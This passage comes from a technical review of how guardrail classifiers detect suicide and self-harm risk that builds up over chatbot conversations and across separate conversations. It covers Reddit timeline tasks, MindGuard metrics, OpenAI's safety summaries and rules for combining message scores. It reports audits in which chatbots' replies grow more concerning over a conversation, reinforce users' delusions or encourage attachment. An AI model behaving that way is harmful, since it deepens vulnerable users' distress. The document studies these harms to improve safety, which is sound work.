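| Split signals | A user mentions wanting to die on Monday and opens a new conversation on Thursday to ask how to write a will | A message in another conversation |

A sudden switch often falls outside the definition of cumulative risk, because the message where it happens may be alarming enough to flag on its own. The same is true when the user mentions wanting to die before asking about the letter. A classifier would probably flag the first statement, but it could still miss the question about the letter, and the danger may be more immediate by then.

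Detecting these patterns requires different kinds of memory. To detect repetition, a classifier could keep a running count, although a high count may only mean that the user often repeats the same complaint. To detect a changed meaning, it has to find the relevant earlier message, even if hundreds of others came in between. When the signals are split between conversations, it needs access to the earlier conversations as well as the current one.

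Gaur and colleagues illustrate how signs of risk can be spread across forums with a Reddit user who posts in three forums within about ten days. The user first writes about intrusive thoughts in a forum on borderline personality disorder. A week later, they write about isolation and worthlessness on r/SuicideWatch and, on the same day, about hopelessness and sleepless nights in a depression forum. A couple of days after that, they return to r/SuicideWatch with a plan to die. A moderator who saw only the depression forum would see just one of the four posts.

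### Mood changes in Reddit timelines

Most of the evidence on detecting change in people's writing comes from social media. CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, has run three competitions on timelines, each made up of one person's posts in chronological order.

*Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which teams had to label each post as part of a switch, part of an escalation or neither. In a switch, the person's mood changes suddenly from positive to negative or the other way round. In an escalation, it gradually becomes very negative or very positive. Both labels include improvements, so a system that found every change of mood would also flag people who had started to feel better.

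The data included 256 timelines with 6,205 posts by 186 Reddit users, and most timelines covered about two months. Four trained annotators read each timeline and marked where changes began, peaked and ended. For each label, the agreement column below gives the percentage of posts on which at least three annotators agreed, out of all posts that any annotator had given that label. The baseline is a simple classifier that used only the words in a single post.

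| Label | Share of test posts | Agreement | F1, single-post baseline | F1, best system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Switch | 8% | 0.264 | 0.044 | 0.376 |
| Escalation | 20% | 0.309 | 0.540 | 0.662 |
| Neither | 72% | 0.832 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

The baseline detected many of the escalations but almost none of the switches, probably because posts near the peak of an escalation are intense on their own, whereas a switch can only be recognised by comparing a post with the one before it. The best system, with a macro-F1 of 0.649, used the whole timeline, and the runner-up used the differences between consecutive posts. Tsakalidis and colleagues conclude that modelling the sequence is important. But the best system detected only about 30% of the posts in switches, and roughly half of the posts it labelled as switches were something else.

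The low agreement also limits what these scores can show. When the annotators split two to two, the organisers counted the post as a change, so many positive labels had the support of only half the annotators.

The organisers hoped that mood changes would help to identify people at risk of suicide, and in a second task, teams graded each person's risk. Two teams made a separate submission for this task using their predicted mood changes, but neither improved its results. The two teams with the best macro-F1 for risk used some information about mood changes in other ways. The risk test included only 32 people, so it remains unclear whether mood changes help to identify risk.

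*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the labels for change with a well-being score from 1 to 10 for each post. Two master's students in clinical psychology scored 437 posts in 40 timelines, taking earlier posts into account. Both students scored 23 of the posts, and their scores agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect).

The best system had a mean squared error of 1.92, or a typical error of about 1.4 points. Always guessing 7, the most common score, gave a mean squared error of 7.30. But the best system was much less accurate for people with serious impairment (scores of 1 to 4), with a mean squared error of 3.04, compared with 0.65 for people with scores of 7 to 10. Another team's system had a slightly worse overall error of 2.26 but only 1.41 for serious impairment, so it would be the better choice for finding people in difficulty.

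Adding earlier posts did not improve the organisers' own baselines overall. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, had an error of 4.22 when it read only the current post and 4.46 when it also read the recent ones. With the recent posts, its error fell from 4.67 to 1.67 for people with serious impairment but rose from 3.20 to 7.06 for people who were doing well. The model probably gave lower scores to nearly everyone once it had read about their past troubles. A guardrail classifier with the same tendency would find more people in danger but raise many more false alarms.

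Tseriotou and colleagues suspect that the well-being scores were also a poor test of whether reading a person's earlier posts helps, because the scores rarely changed by two points or more between posts. Changes in the scores correlated only moderately (0.44) with the mood changes that annotators had marked in 2022.

The 2026 competition returned to switches and escalations (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*). Teams trained their systems on timelines from 30 people and tested them on timelines from 10. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) reports fourth place with an F1 of 0.572. The organisers' strongest baseline, a version of the time-aware model TempoFormer, had the same score. This F1 is the average of a score for posts and a score for whole timelines, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.649 from 2022.

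Results from so few people are unstable. *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) lists two TempoFormer attempts that scored 0.215 and 0.414, far below the organisers' result with the same kind of model. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, reached 0.55 with a model that read only two posts at a time. With about 500 training examples, models that read more posts tended to memorise the training data, although a longer window should in principle show an escalation more clearly.

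In all these competitions, teams receive the complete timeline and can use later posts to interpret earlier ones. The best system of 2022 processed each timeline both forwards and backwards. When Ziaei Bideh and colleagues refined their features and gave their escalation model access to later posts, its post-level F1 rose from 0.585 to 0.714. A guardrail classifier has to decide before the user writes the next message, so scores that depend on later posts overstate what it could achieve.

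### When the order of posts helps

Reading posts in order may matter more for some kinds of risk than for others. Gaur and colleagues compared two models on the same 448 Reddit users and the same labels, which psychiatrists had assigned using an adapted C-SSRS. The "time-variant" model processed each user's posts as a sequence, while the "time-invariant" model pooled them, ignoring their order.

The time-variant model did better at recognising users with suicidal thoughts and users who were supporting others, with an AUROC of 0.78. The time-invariant model did better at recognising suicidal behaviour and attempts, with an AUROC of 0.64. These figures concern different groups of users, so the gap between them does not show that the time-variant model is better.

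This may be because suicidal thoughts come and go, while an attempt remains part of a person's history no matter when they mention it. If so, pooling would suit finding people who have ever attempted suicide. The order and dates of the messages are more useful to a chatbot operator who wants to know whether someone is in danger now.

### How quickly suicidal thoughts change

Clinical researchers have studied short-term change more directly by asking people about their thoughts several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes a study in which 54 people who had recently attempted suicide answered questions four times a day for 28 days. About a third of their ratings of suicidal thoughts differed from the previous rating by at least one standard deviation, and the ratings showed no clear upward or downward trend.

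If the ratings had followed a bell curve and each had been unrelated to the one before, about half would have differed by that much. A person's last rating therefore only weakly predicts how they feel a few hours later.

*Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of 23 studies, concludes that suicidal thoughts vary substantially over time. *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth*, which summarises that review, reports that these thoughts often rise or fall sharply within a few hours, and that hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden fluctuate similarly. *Advances in Research on Adolescent Suicide* reports emerging evidence that suicidal thoughts vary at least as much within one person over a day as between people. *Proximal Risk for Suicide*, a study protocol, describes suicidal crises as typically brief.

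If a user seems safe in a morning conversation, that is therefore weak evidence that they are safe in the evening, and a note that someone was in crisis on Monday may be out of date by Tuesday. However, four questionnaires a day cannot show how risk changes within ten minutes. Participants also answer when researchers prompt them, while chatbot users write when they choose, perhaps mostly when they feel worst.

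### Posts days apart and messages seconds apart

The timeline studies measured change over much longer gaps than those in a chatbot conversation, where messages may arrive seconds apart. Tseriotou and colleagues report a median gap of nearly 23 hours in the Reddit data with mood-change labels, and about an hour in similar data from TalkLife, a peer-support platform.

The time over which a change happens affects what it means. If someone's posts become darker over two weeks, their mood has probably worsened, but if their messages become darker over ten minutes, they may have felt the same throughout and only gradually decided to say so. The user in the ten-message conversation may have made the decision before asking for help with the email. An operator should respond in either case, but a researcher who treated the rising scores as a record of the user's mood could be badly wrong.

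Posts also tend to be longer and more self-contained than chat messages. The Reddit posts in the 2025 data averaged well over 100 words or word fragments, enough for the writer to explain the situation. Chat messages are often short requests, like the question about the phone contract, and many make little sense without the previous ones. They may therefore contain nothing that a model trained to compare self-contained posts can use.

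The organisers also chose timelines in which changes were likely to be visible. For the largest part of the 2022 data, they considered only two-month periods in which between 17% and 82% of a person's posts were in mental health forums, and then discarded those an annotator judged unsuitable. Most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot do not discuss mental health. A switch detector that worked on the selected timelines might react to every change of subject in these conversations, such as a move from holiday plans to a tax problem.

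In the timeline studies, annotators who could read a whole timeline at leisure often disagreed about where a change began and ended. Clinicians marking the onset of a change in a chat log face a similar task with less text in each message, and there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely without careful definitions.

### Notes that carry risk between conversations

A classifier can connect signals from separate conversations only if some record carries over from one to the next. OpenAI introduced such a record, called safety summaries, in May 2026. A model trained to reason about safety writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps each note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes these notes from ChatGPT's general memory of a user. Mental health experts advised the company on when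 to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long to keep using it.

The notes' limited lifetime is consistent with the evidence that suicidal thoughts can change within hours, but OpenAI does not state how long they last. ChatGPT will miss a crisis that builds up over weeks if the notes expire too soon, and may treat someone who has recovered as still in danger if the notes last too long.

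OpenAI reports how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in difficult test conversations, before and after it introduced the notes and trained ChatGPT to use context better.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The gains in long single conversations presumably come mainly from the training, since the earlier messages are already in the model's context. The results across several conversations are better evidence of the notes' effect, though ChatGPT's training to use the notes also contributes to those results.

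Without absolute rates, readers cannot tell how safe the updated system is. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, or from 10% to 15%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the share could have risen from 40% to 90%.

If the 50% improvement is relative, ChatGPT had previously given the intended reply in at most about 67% of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, since a share cannot exceed 100%. If the improvement is in percentage points, the earlier share was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT had failed in at least a third of these conversations. By the same calculation, it had failed in at least 28% of the tests on these topics that spanned several conversations. These were deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate among ordinary users could be very different.

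OpenAI has not released the test conversations, and its announcement does not give their number. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether the risk in them was cumulative, or whether a classifier that read only the last message would have found it. The announcement also omits how often a dangerous conversation leads to a note and how often a harmless one does, the two figures that would help most in judging the notes as a detection system.

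OpenAI did rate the content of the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations in which nothing the user writes would reveal it. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which is some evidence that the notes do not make ChatGPT noticeably overcautious.

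### The chatbot's contribution

The timeline studies could ignore other people's replies, but a chatbot answers every message, and its answers may raise or lower the risk. Mishra and colleagues therefore score each user message together with the chatbot's reply.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots from five companies in 810 simulated conversations. A language model played users, each with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with every chatbot. Another model rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

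Replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. The rise was steeper with simulated users who had mania or psychosis than with those who had depression. The researchers sorted the conversations into four groups: those where replies stayed safe throughout, those where concern grew gradually, those where it appeared early and persisted, and those where it rose and then fell. An evaluation of only the final reply would miss earlier harm in conversations that had recovered by then.

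Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that ordinary supportive behaviour can reinforce a user's problem. For example, a chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone who has delusions may strengthen them, even if each reply sounds kind. To test whether one reply affects the next, they took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 for concern on a scale from 1 to 10, replaced the first such reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The effect is small, but it did not fade measurably in that time.

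Two features of the audit may exaggerate the rise. The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures and could adjust their approach after each reply, so their later messages may have been better at provoking them. Conversations also ended when the simulated user's model judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. Those that ended in failure therefore tend to finish on a high score, which alone would make later turns look worse.

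Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed close to the lowest possible score across the different kinds of user, so the rise was not inevitable. Newer models have replaced most of the nine, and the later versions in the audit were generally safer than the earlier ones, except for xAI's Grok.

The ratings are only moderately reliable. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the automated judge's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, about as well as two clinicians' ratings correlated with each other (0.41).

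In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft looked for similar patterns in real conversations. They defined eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions, encouraging the user's attachment and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. A simple classifier picked out possible cases and a language model confirmed or rejected them. On replies labelled by a person, this combination had an average precision of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.76.

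Akpinar and colleagues applied it to 6,237 replies in 705 conversations from a study of delusions linked to chatbot use. They found at least one of the behaviours in 14.9% of the replies. When a reply showed a given behaviour, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to show it too. Encouraging attachment was the most persistent behaviour, at 7.3 times. If 2% of all replies encouraged attachment, about 15% of the replies immediately after those would also encourage it. Different behaviours also appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as expected by chance.

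This clustering does not show that the behaviours build up. Suppose a chatbot claims to have emotions in a random half of its replies in one conversation, and never does so in nine others of the same length. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate straight after such a reply is 50%, even though the conversation gets no worse from beginning to end. To separate escalation from differences between conversations, researchers would have to compare early and late replies within the same conversation. Some of the overlap between behaviours may also come from their definitions, since "I missed you" can count as both claiming emotion and encouraging attachment.

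Akpinar and colleagues state that the behaviours are risk factors, not evidence that a user came to harm. They call for studies that link patterns in the replies to separate assessments of how users fare. Until such studies exist, an operator can treat a cluster of these replies as a reason to look more closely at a conversation. Clinicians who read both the user's messages and the replies still have to provide the reference standard for the user's risk.

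## From message scores to a verdict on the conversation

A message-level classifier scores each user message, but an operator usually has to decide what to do about a whole conversation. The simplest rule flags a conversation as soon as the classifier flags any message in it. This rule can flag most safe conversations even if the classifier raises few false alarms per message. It can also find nearly all of the risky conversations when the classifier misses almost half of the risky messages.

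### The evidence behind MindGuard

To build the MindGuard test set, Farinhas and colleagues asked ten licensed clinical psychologists to play patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot. The psychologists used seven patient profiles, such as a retired lawyer and a single mother, and acted out low-risk and high-risk versions of each. Their instructions were to continue for 25 minutes and send at least ten messages. Three other psychologists then labelled the user messages in 67 of the conversations as safe, self-harm or harm to others, and the majority label became final. They could read only the conversation up to the message they were labelling, and the software hid the chatbot's reply until they had submitted a label.

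The test set has 1,134 user messages, about 17 per conversation. Of these, 42 (3.7%) are unsafe, 20 for self-harm and 22 for harm to others, and they come from 17 conversations. The table compares six classifiers. The last two columns show how many messages each classifier flagged at its default setting.

| Classifier | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% sensitivity | Unsafe messages flagged, of 42 | Safe messages flagged, of 1,092 |
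|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 79.9% | 9 | 22 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 8.8% | 21 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 93.1% | 26 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 13.3% | 30 | 17 |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 5.5% | 36 | 40 |
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 5.4% | 37 | 32 |

MindGuard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B have nearly the same AUROC, but at their default thresholds MindGuard detected 37 unsafe messages and Llama Guard only 21. Much of that gap comes from the difference in thresholds. If an operator lowered both thresholds enough to detect 90% of the unsafe messages, Llama Guard would raise about 72 false alarms and MindGuard about 34. MindGuard would still be clearly better, but by a smaller margin than at the default thresholds.

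Lowering the threshold would not help gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. Its yes-or-no verdicts alone would give an AUROC of about 0.80, almost the same as the 0.795 from its scores, so the scores add very little information.

With default settings, all five unsafe messages that MindGuard 8B missed were about self-harm. It found 15 of the 20 unsafe self-harm messages, no more than gpt-oss-safeguard 120B did, so its lead over that model came entirely from detecting threats to others. A single score for "unsafe" hides this difference, which would matter to an operator mainly concerned with suicide.

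Training on mental health conversations did help. Farinhas and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guardrail, on 5,812 labelled messages from simulated therapy. At 95% sensitivity, this reduced the 8-billion-parameter version's false-alarm rate from 25.7% (in Qwen3Guard's stricter setting) to 5.4%.

These figures depend on only 42 unsafe messages. A sensitivity of 95% means finding 40 of them, so the score of a single message determines the threshold and therefore the 5.4%. That calculation also uses the test labels to choose the threshold. An operator who has to choose one in advance may get a different sensitivity, false-alarm rate or both.

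Sensitivity estimates are less certain because messages are grouped into conversations. At its default setting, MindGuard 8B detects 37 of the 42 unsafe messages, a sensitivity of 0.88. If the 42 messages were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.75 to 0.95. But a classifier that misses one veiled hint from a user will probably miss the next one too. If it always detected either all or none of the unsafe messages in a conversation, there would be only 17 independent cases, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.66 to 0.97.

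Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole conversations. They draw 67 conversations at random from the 67, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the sensitivity. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the Sword Health study, uses a version of this method with 10,000 resamples.

Farinhas and colleagues also tested how MindGuard affects a chatbot's behaviour. In 725 simulated conversations, a language model played a user who began with everyday stress and revealed a crisis at a set point. Another language model, GLM-4.6, played the therapist and failed to respond to the crisis in 25.1% of the conversations without a classifier and 7.6% with MindGuard 4B. The test contained no safe conversations, so a classifier that flagged every message might have done even better. GLM-4.6 had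 also played the patients and assigned the labels in MindGuard's training data. Because it judged the outcomes of this test too, MindGuard may have had an advantage over the other classifiers.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a share f of safe messages and its errors are independent. The chance that it leaves one safe message unflagged is 1 − f, and the chance that it leaves all n messages in a safe conversation unflagged is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

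conversation false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For MindGuard 8B at 95% sensitivity, f is 5.4%, and a typical conversation in the test set has 17 user messages. That gives 1 − 0.946¹⁷, or about 61%. The rate rises quickly with length:

| False-alarm rate per message | 10 messages | 17 messages | 50 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.4% | 43% | 61% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 16% | 39% | 63% |
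| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

To flag no more than 5% of safe 17-message conversations, a classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per message, roughly one-eighteenth of 5.4%.

The true figure for MindGuard is probably well below 61%, because false alarms tend to cluster. A user who jokes darkly or often mentions a past suicide attempt may set off a classifier several times, while most users never do. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages in nine conversations out of ten and 45% in the tenth. The average is still 5.4%, but only about 24% of 17-message conversations would contain a false alarm. At the extreme, if the classifier flagged every message in some safe conversations and none in the others, the rate for conversations would also be 5.4%.

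The 5.4% also covers safe messages in the 17 conversations that contain unsafe messages. Messages just before or after a disclosure are probably easier to flag by mistake, and flagging them does not add a false alarm on a safe conversation. Farinhas and colleagues have released the classifiers and the test conversations, so anyone can count how many of the 50 safe conversations MindGuard flags, which would be more reliable than using the formula.

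### High sensitivity for conversations, low sensitivity for messages

The Sword Health study measured both rates on the same 400 conversations. It tested a classifier similar to MindGuard together with the larger language model that reviews its flags, so the results do not show how the classifier would perform alone.

| | Per conversation | Per message |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.57 |
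| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The system missed 43% of the risky messages but only 8% of the risky conversations, because most risky conversations contained several risky messages and the system had to find only one. If a system finds each risky message with probability s, and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds at least one of k risky messages is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.57 and k = 3, this chance is 0.92.

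The published rates imply that a risky conversation had between four and five risky messages on average. If the system missed each of these messages independently, its sensitivity for a typical risky conversation would be about 0.97 or higher. The actual sensitivity is lower, presumably because some conversations had only one or two risky messages and because the system was more likely to miss a message if it had missed others from the same user.

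Specificity, by contrast, fell from 96% per message to 85% per conversation. The conversations averaged about 14 messages, so if false alarms were independent, a 4% rate per message would have produced false alarms in about 44% of the safe ones. The system flagged only 15%, which is good evidence that false alarms cluster. Length also mattered less than the formula predicts. The system left 85% of safe conversations with up to 10 messages unflagged, 86% of those with 11 to 18, and 83% of longer ones. But the longest group had only 18 safe conversations, so a decline with length could easily have gone unnoticed.

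The Sword Health researchers attribute the low per-message sensitivity partly to the difficulty of identifying exactly when risk begins. The "any psychologist" rule probably also contributed, because it counts as risky some messages that most of the psychologists considered safe.

The language model that reviews the flags can greatly reduce false alarms. On single messages from the NVIDIA dataset, it raised specificity from 0.900 to 0.984, while sensitivity fell only from 0.888 to 0.877. If errors were independent across messages, this would reduce the share of safe 17-message conversations with at least one false alarm from 83% to 24%. On posts from CRADLE Bench, specificity rose only from 0.925 to 0.941.

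The safety measure determines which result matters more. If the operator shows a banner once and leaves it in place, flagging the conversation may be enough. If the chatbot has to respond to each new disclosure, a sensitivity of 0.57 is a serious weakness. A system can also be right about a conversation by accident. If it wrongly flags a joke in message 2 and misses a suicide plan in message 30, it still counts as having flagged a risky conversation.

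### Five ways to combine scores

Flagging a conversation when any message is flagged is the same as scoring the conversation by its highest message score. This works well when one message makes the danger clear, but eight worrying messages count no more than one. Because the highest score cannot fall as a conversation continues, later small talk does not lower the result, but false alarms build up. An operator who uses this rule should set the threshold by how many safe conversations it flags, rather than how many safe messages.

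Averaging the message scores removes the effect of conversation length but can hide a crisis. If a user sends 19 messages that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.95, the average is 0.095. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that even an average that gives more weight to later messages can never exceed the highest score, so if no single message reaches the threshold, the average won't either, however long the pattern continues.

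Averages are more useful for describing conduct over a whole conversation. When Weilnhammer and colleagues rated chatbot replies separately, the average closely tracked the rating of the full conversation. But they were measuring the chatbot's behaviour, which can be poor throughout a conversation, whereas a single sentence can show that a user is in danger.

A recent window uses only the last few messages, so it responds quickly to change and old remarks eventually stop counting. But an early mention of wanting to die may have left the window by the time the user asks about a farewell letter. Longer windows reduce this problem. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divides chats into blocks of 50 lines, long enough to show how people respond to each other and short enough for a language model or a human reviewer to handle.

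A running sum adds up evidence over time, so several moderately worrying messages can together trigger an alarm. Corll relates this idea to CUSUM (cumulative sum), a statistical method for detecting a change in a series of measurements. Corll's formula instead starts with the highest message score and adds at most 0.45, depending on what share of the messages look suspicious. Because it uses a share and not a count, four suspicious messages out of four add as much as 40 out of 40.

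Finally, a language model can read the whole conversation and give one verdict. It can connect a remark about a party with a cancellation 20 messages later, which no calculation on separate scores can do. But it may make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, which is one reason the Roblox study used shorter blocks. It also has to run again after every message if the operator wants a warning before the conversation ends. For a conversation with 17 user messages, that means processing 153 user messages in total, unless the system stores and reuses its earlier work.

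### A running sum, step by step

Suppose the running sum starts at 0. For each message, it rises by the score minus 0.25, or falls if the score is below 0.25, but it never goes below 0. The system raises an alarm when the sum reaches 0.6:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score − 0.25)

In the following invented conversation, every score is below 0.5, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

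| Message | Score | Score − 0.25 | Running sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The alarm comes at message 8. Suppose another user is sad but safe, and every message scores 0.30. The sum rises by 0.05 per message and reaches 0.6 at message 12, so the system raises a false alarm about someone whose condition has not changed. Any steady score above 0.25 will eventually trigger an alarm.

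Raising the allowance from 0.25 to 0.30 would prevent that false alarm, but it would also delay the alarm in the first conversation. The sum there would reach only 0.48 by message 8, so the alarm would not sound until another worrying message arrived. The allowance should lie between the typical scores of safe conversations and those of risky ones, and no allowance will work well if these scores overlap heavily.

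The next table compares the rules after eight messages.

| Rule | Rising scores | Steady scores of 0.30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest score | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average of the last three | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Running sum | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The average cannot distinguish the two conversations. With a threshold of 0.4, the three-message window would flag the rising scores at message 7 and never flag the steady ones. It would do worse if the user alternated between worrying remarks and practical questions. The running sum is also somewhat vulnerable to this pattern, because a few ordinary messages can bring it back to 0.

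None of these calculations can recover information that the classifier did not use. In the earlier ten-message conversation that began with an email asking for a week off, the running sum never exceeds 0.05 when each message is scored alone. When the scores take the history into account, they reach 0.61 at message 7, so even the highest-score rule would catch that conversation.

Adding up history-based scores can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a user mentions a passing wish to be dead, and the classifier then gives every later message 0.45 because of it. The running sum would reach 0.6 after three more messages, even if they were about the weather, because the system would count the same evidence each time. A running sum therefore works better with scores that measure what each message adds.

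### Comparing the rules on conversations of equal length

Length can distort any comparison of these rules. Mishra and colleagues give the example of CoSafe, a dataset where every gradually escalating conversation has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one. Message count alone therefore gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The highest score and the running sum can both benefit from this difference, because longer conversations give them more chances to rise.

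Mishra and colleagues therefore generated conversations with exactly eight user messages each, and paired attempts to extract forbidden or private information with harmless conversations on similar topics. On the 240 test conversations, the highest-score rule had an AUROC of 0.553 and a sliding window had 0.538. A small model trained on the sequence of signals scored 0.993, and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.000 when it read the full transcript.

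The models that use the whole sequence did much better than the two simple rules, but those rules used only a measure of how far the conversation had moved from its opening topic. The highest-score rule had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on two of the three kinds of harmful conversation and 0.000 on the third, where the harmless conversations happened to move further from their opening topic. The failure came from this measure, so it does not show that taking the highest risk score is a bad rule.

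The perfect score for reading the transcript may also be partly due to the artificial conversations. Llama Guard 3 1B scored close to 1.0 on similar generated conversations but 0.695 when the harmful ones came from human testers. Mishra and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini too slow and expensive for routine use, at one to three seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation. But checking a million conversations once each would cost about $300, which seems manageable. Checking after every message would cost more, and sending private conversations to another company may be a greater obstacle than the price.

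### Testing whether a classifier uses the history

A classifier that receives the earlier messages may still base its verdict almost entirely on the last one. Researchers can test for this by running the classifier on the same final messages and changing only the history.

| What the classifier receives | What it means if the results hardly change |
|---|---|
| The current message alone | The history adds little on this test set |
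| The earlier messages in random order, then the current one | The classifier does not rely on their order |
| Earlier messages from another conversation of the same length, then the current one | It does not rely on what this user said before |
| The real history with one crucial message edited | It does not use that message |

When shuffling a conversation, researchers should keep each user message with the chatbot's reply so that the text still makes sense. The order matters if a user writes "I can't go on" and later "I rang my sister and feel better". A clinician would be more worried if those messages were reversed. In other cases, a classifier can ignore the order and still be right, because it only needs to detect that the user mentioned wanting to die at some point.

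A classifier trained on full conversations may do badly on single messages just because they differ from its training data. A fairer test would also include a version trained without history. Researchers should compare all versions at the same false-alarm rate, since history may raise or lower every score, making the same threshold stricter for one version than for another.

The overall result can also hide the effect of conversation history, because a classifier can do well without it if most of the unsafe messages in a test set are explicit. Clinicians could label each message twice, first alone and then after reading the earlier messages. The messages whose labels change would test whether the classifier uses the history. MindGuard's AUROC of 0.982 does not show how many of its 42 unsafe messages depend on history in this way.

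Some researchers deliberately leave out the conversation history. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), GPT-5-mini rated each chatbot reply from a description of the user's situation, without the earlier exchanges, so that the chatbot's previous behaviour would not influence the rating. This makes sense for judging a single reply, but the user's earlier messages are part of the evidence about the user's risk, and removing them would often make that judgement worse.

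### What published comparisons found

In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on suicide risk. They collected chats from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide and divided them into 13,312 segments averaging 19 messages each. Language models sorted the segments into six categories, from no risk to encouraging suicide. In one version of the test, the models received the whole segment, and in another, only the suspicious message from the user in question.

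Removing the context modestly lowered macro-F1 for 18 of the 21 models in the main comparison, and the median loss was three percentage points. GPT-5 fell from 72.0 to 69.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76.4 to 73.4. Three models improved, among them Qwen3-32B, which rose from 62.5 to 67.9. Extra text can apparently interfere with classification in some models.

Wang and colleagues probably underestimate the value of context for chatbot conversations. They found the suspicious messages by searching for words and slang associated with suicide, so each message already contained a clue. A question about cancelling a phone contract would not have entered the dataset. They also labelled some of the data by having 17 language models vote, and excluded the 36% of cases without sufficient agreement. Those may well have been the ambiguous cases, where context matters most.

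Adding earlier posts also had mixed effects on the well-being scores in the 2025 CLPsych competition, so whether history helps seems to depend on both the model and the material.

A stronger test changes the history and keeps the final message the same. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark for everyday hazards in conversations with text and images, does this with 60 pairs of conversations. In one pair, the user wants to enter a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. Everything else is identical, so a model can answer both versions correctly only if it uses the earlier message.

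GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the danger was present and in 85.0% when it was not. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%. These results show that strong models can use a single earlier fact, although Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers, including its own. In half of the pairs, the chatbot's earlier replies were neutral acknowledgements, so they were less likely to reveal the danger. The difference between the versions with and without the danger was only slightly smaller in those pairs.

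The vehicle height is an explicit number, but signs of suicide risk are often vague and spread over many messages. Researchers could still use the same design. For example, the message "I won't need the week off after all" could follow either "My trip fell through" or "I can't keep pretending to be fine". A classifier that gave both versions the same score would not be using the earlier message.

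### Labels that depend on later messages

People who label a message should not see the messages that follow it, because a guardrail classifier has no access to them either. Wang and colleagues built their segments from messages before and after the suspicious one. In one example, a user writes about dying and suicide, and experts rate the risk as low because a friend's next message explains that she has just lost a game. Flagging the user's message as it arrived would have been reasonable, but under this label the flag would count as a false alarm.

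Labelling messages in hindsight can also make a classifier appear to have missed risk in harmless-looking messages. Someone who has read the whole ten-message conversation may label the question about the phone contract as risky, even though the user had not yet mentioned bills, the car or feeling calm. If the test counts that message as risky, it rewards classifiers for flagging ordinary requests.

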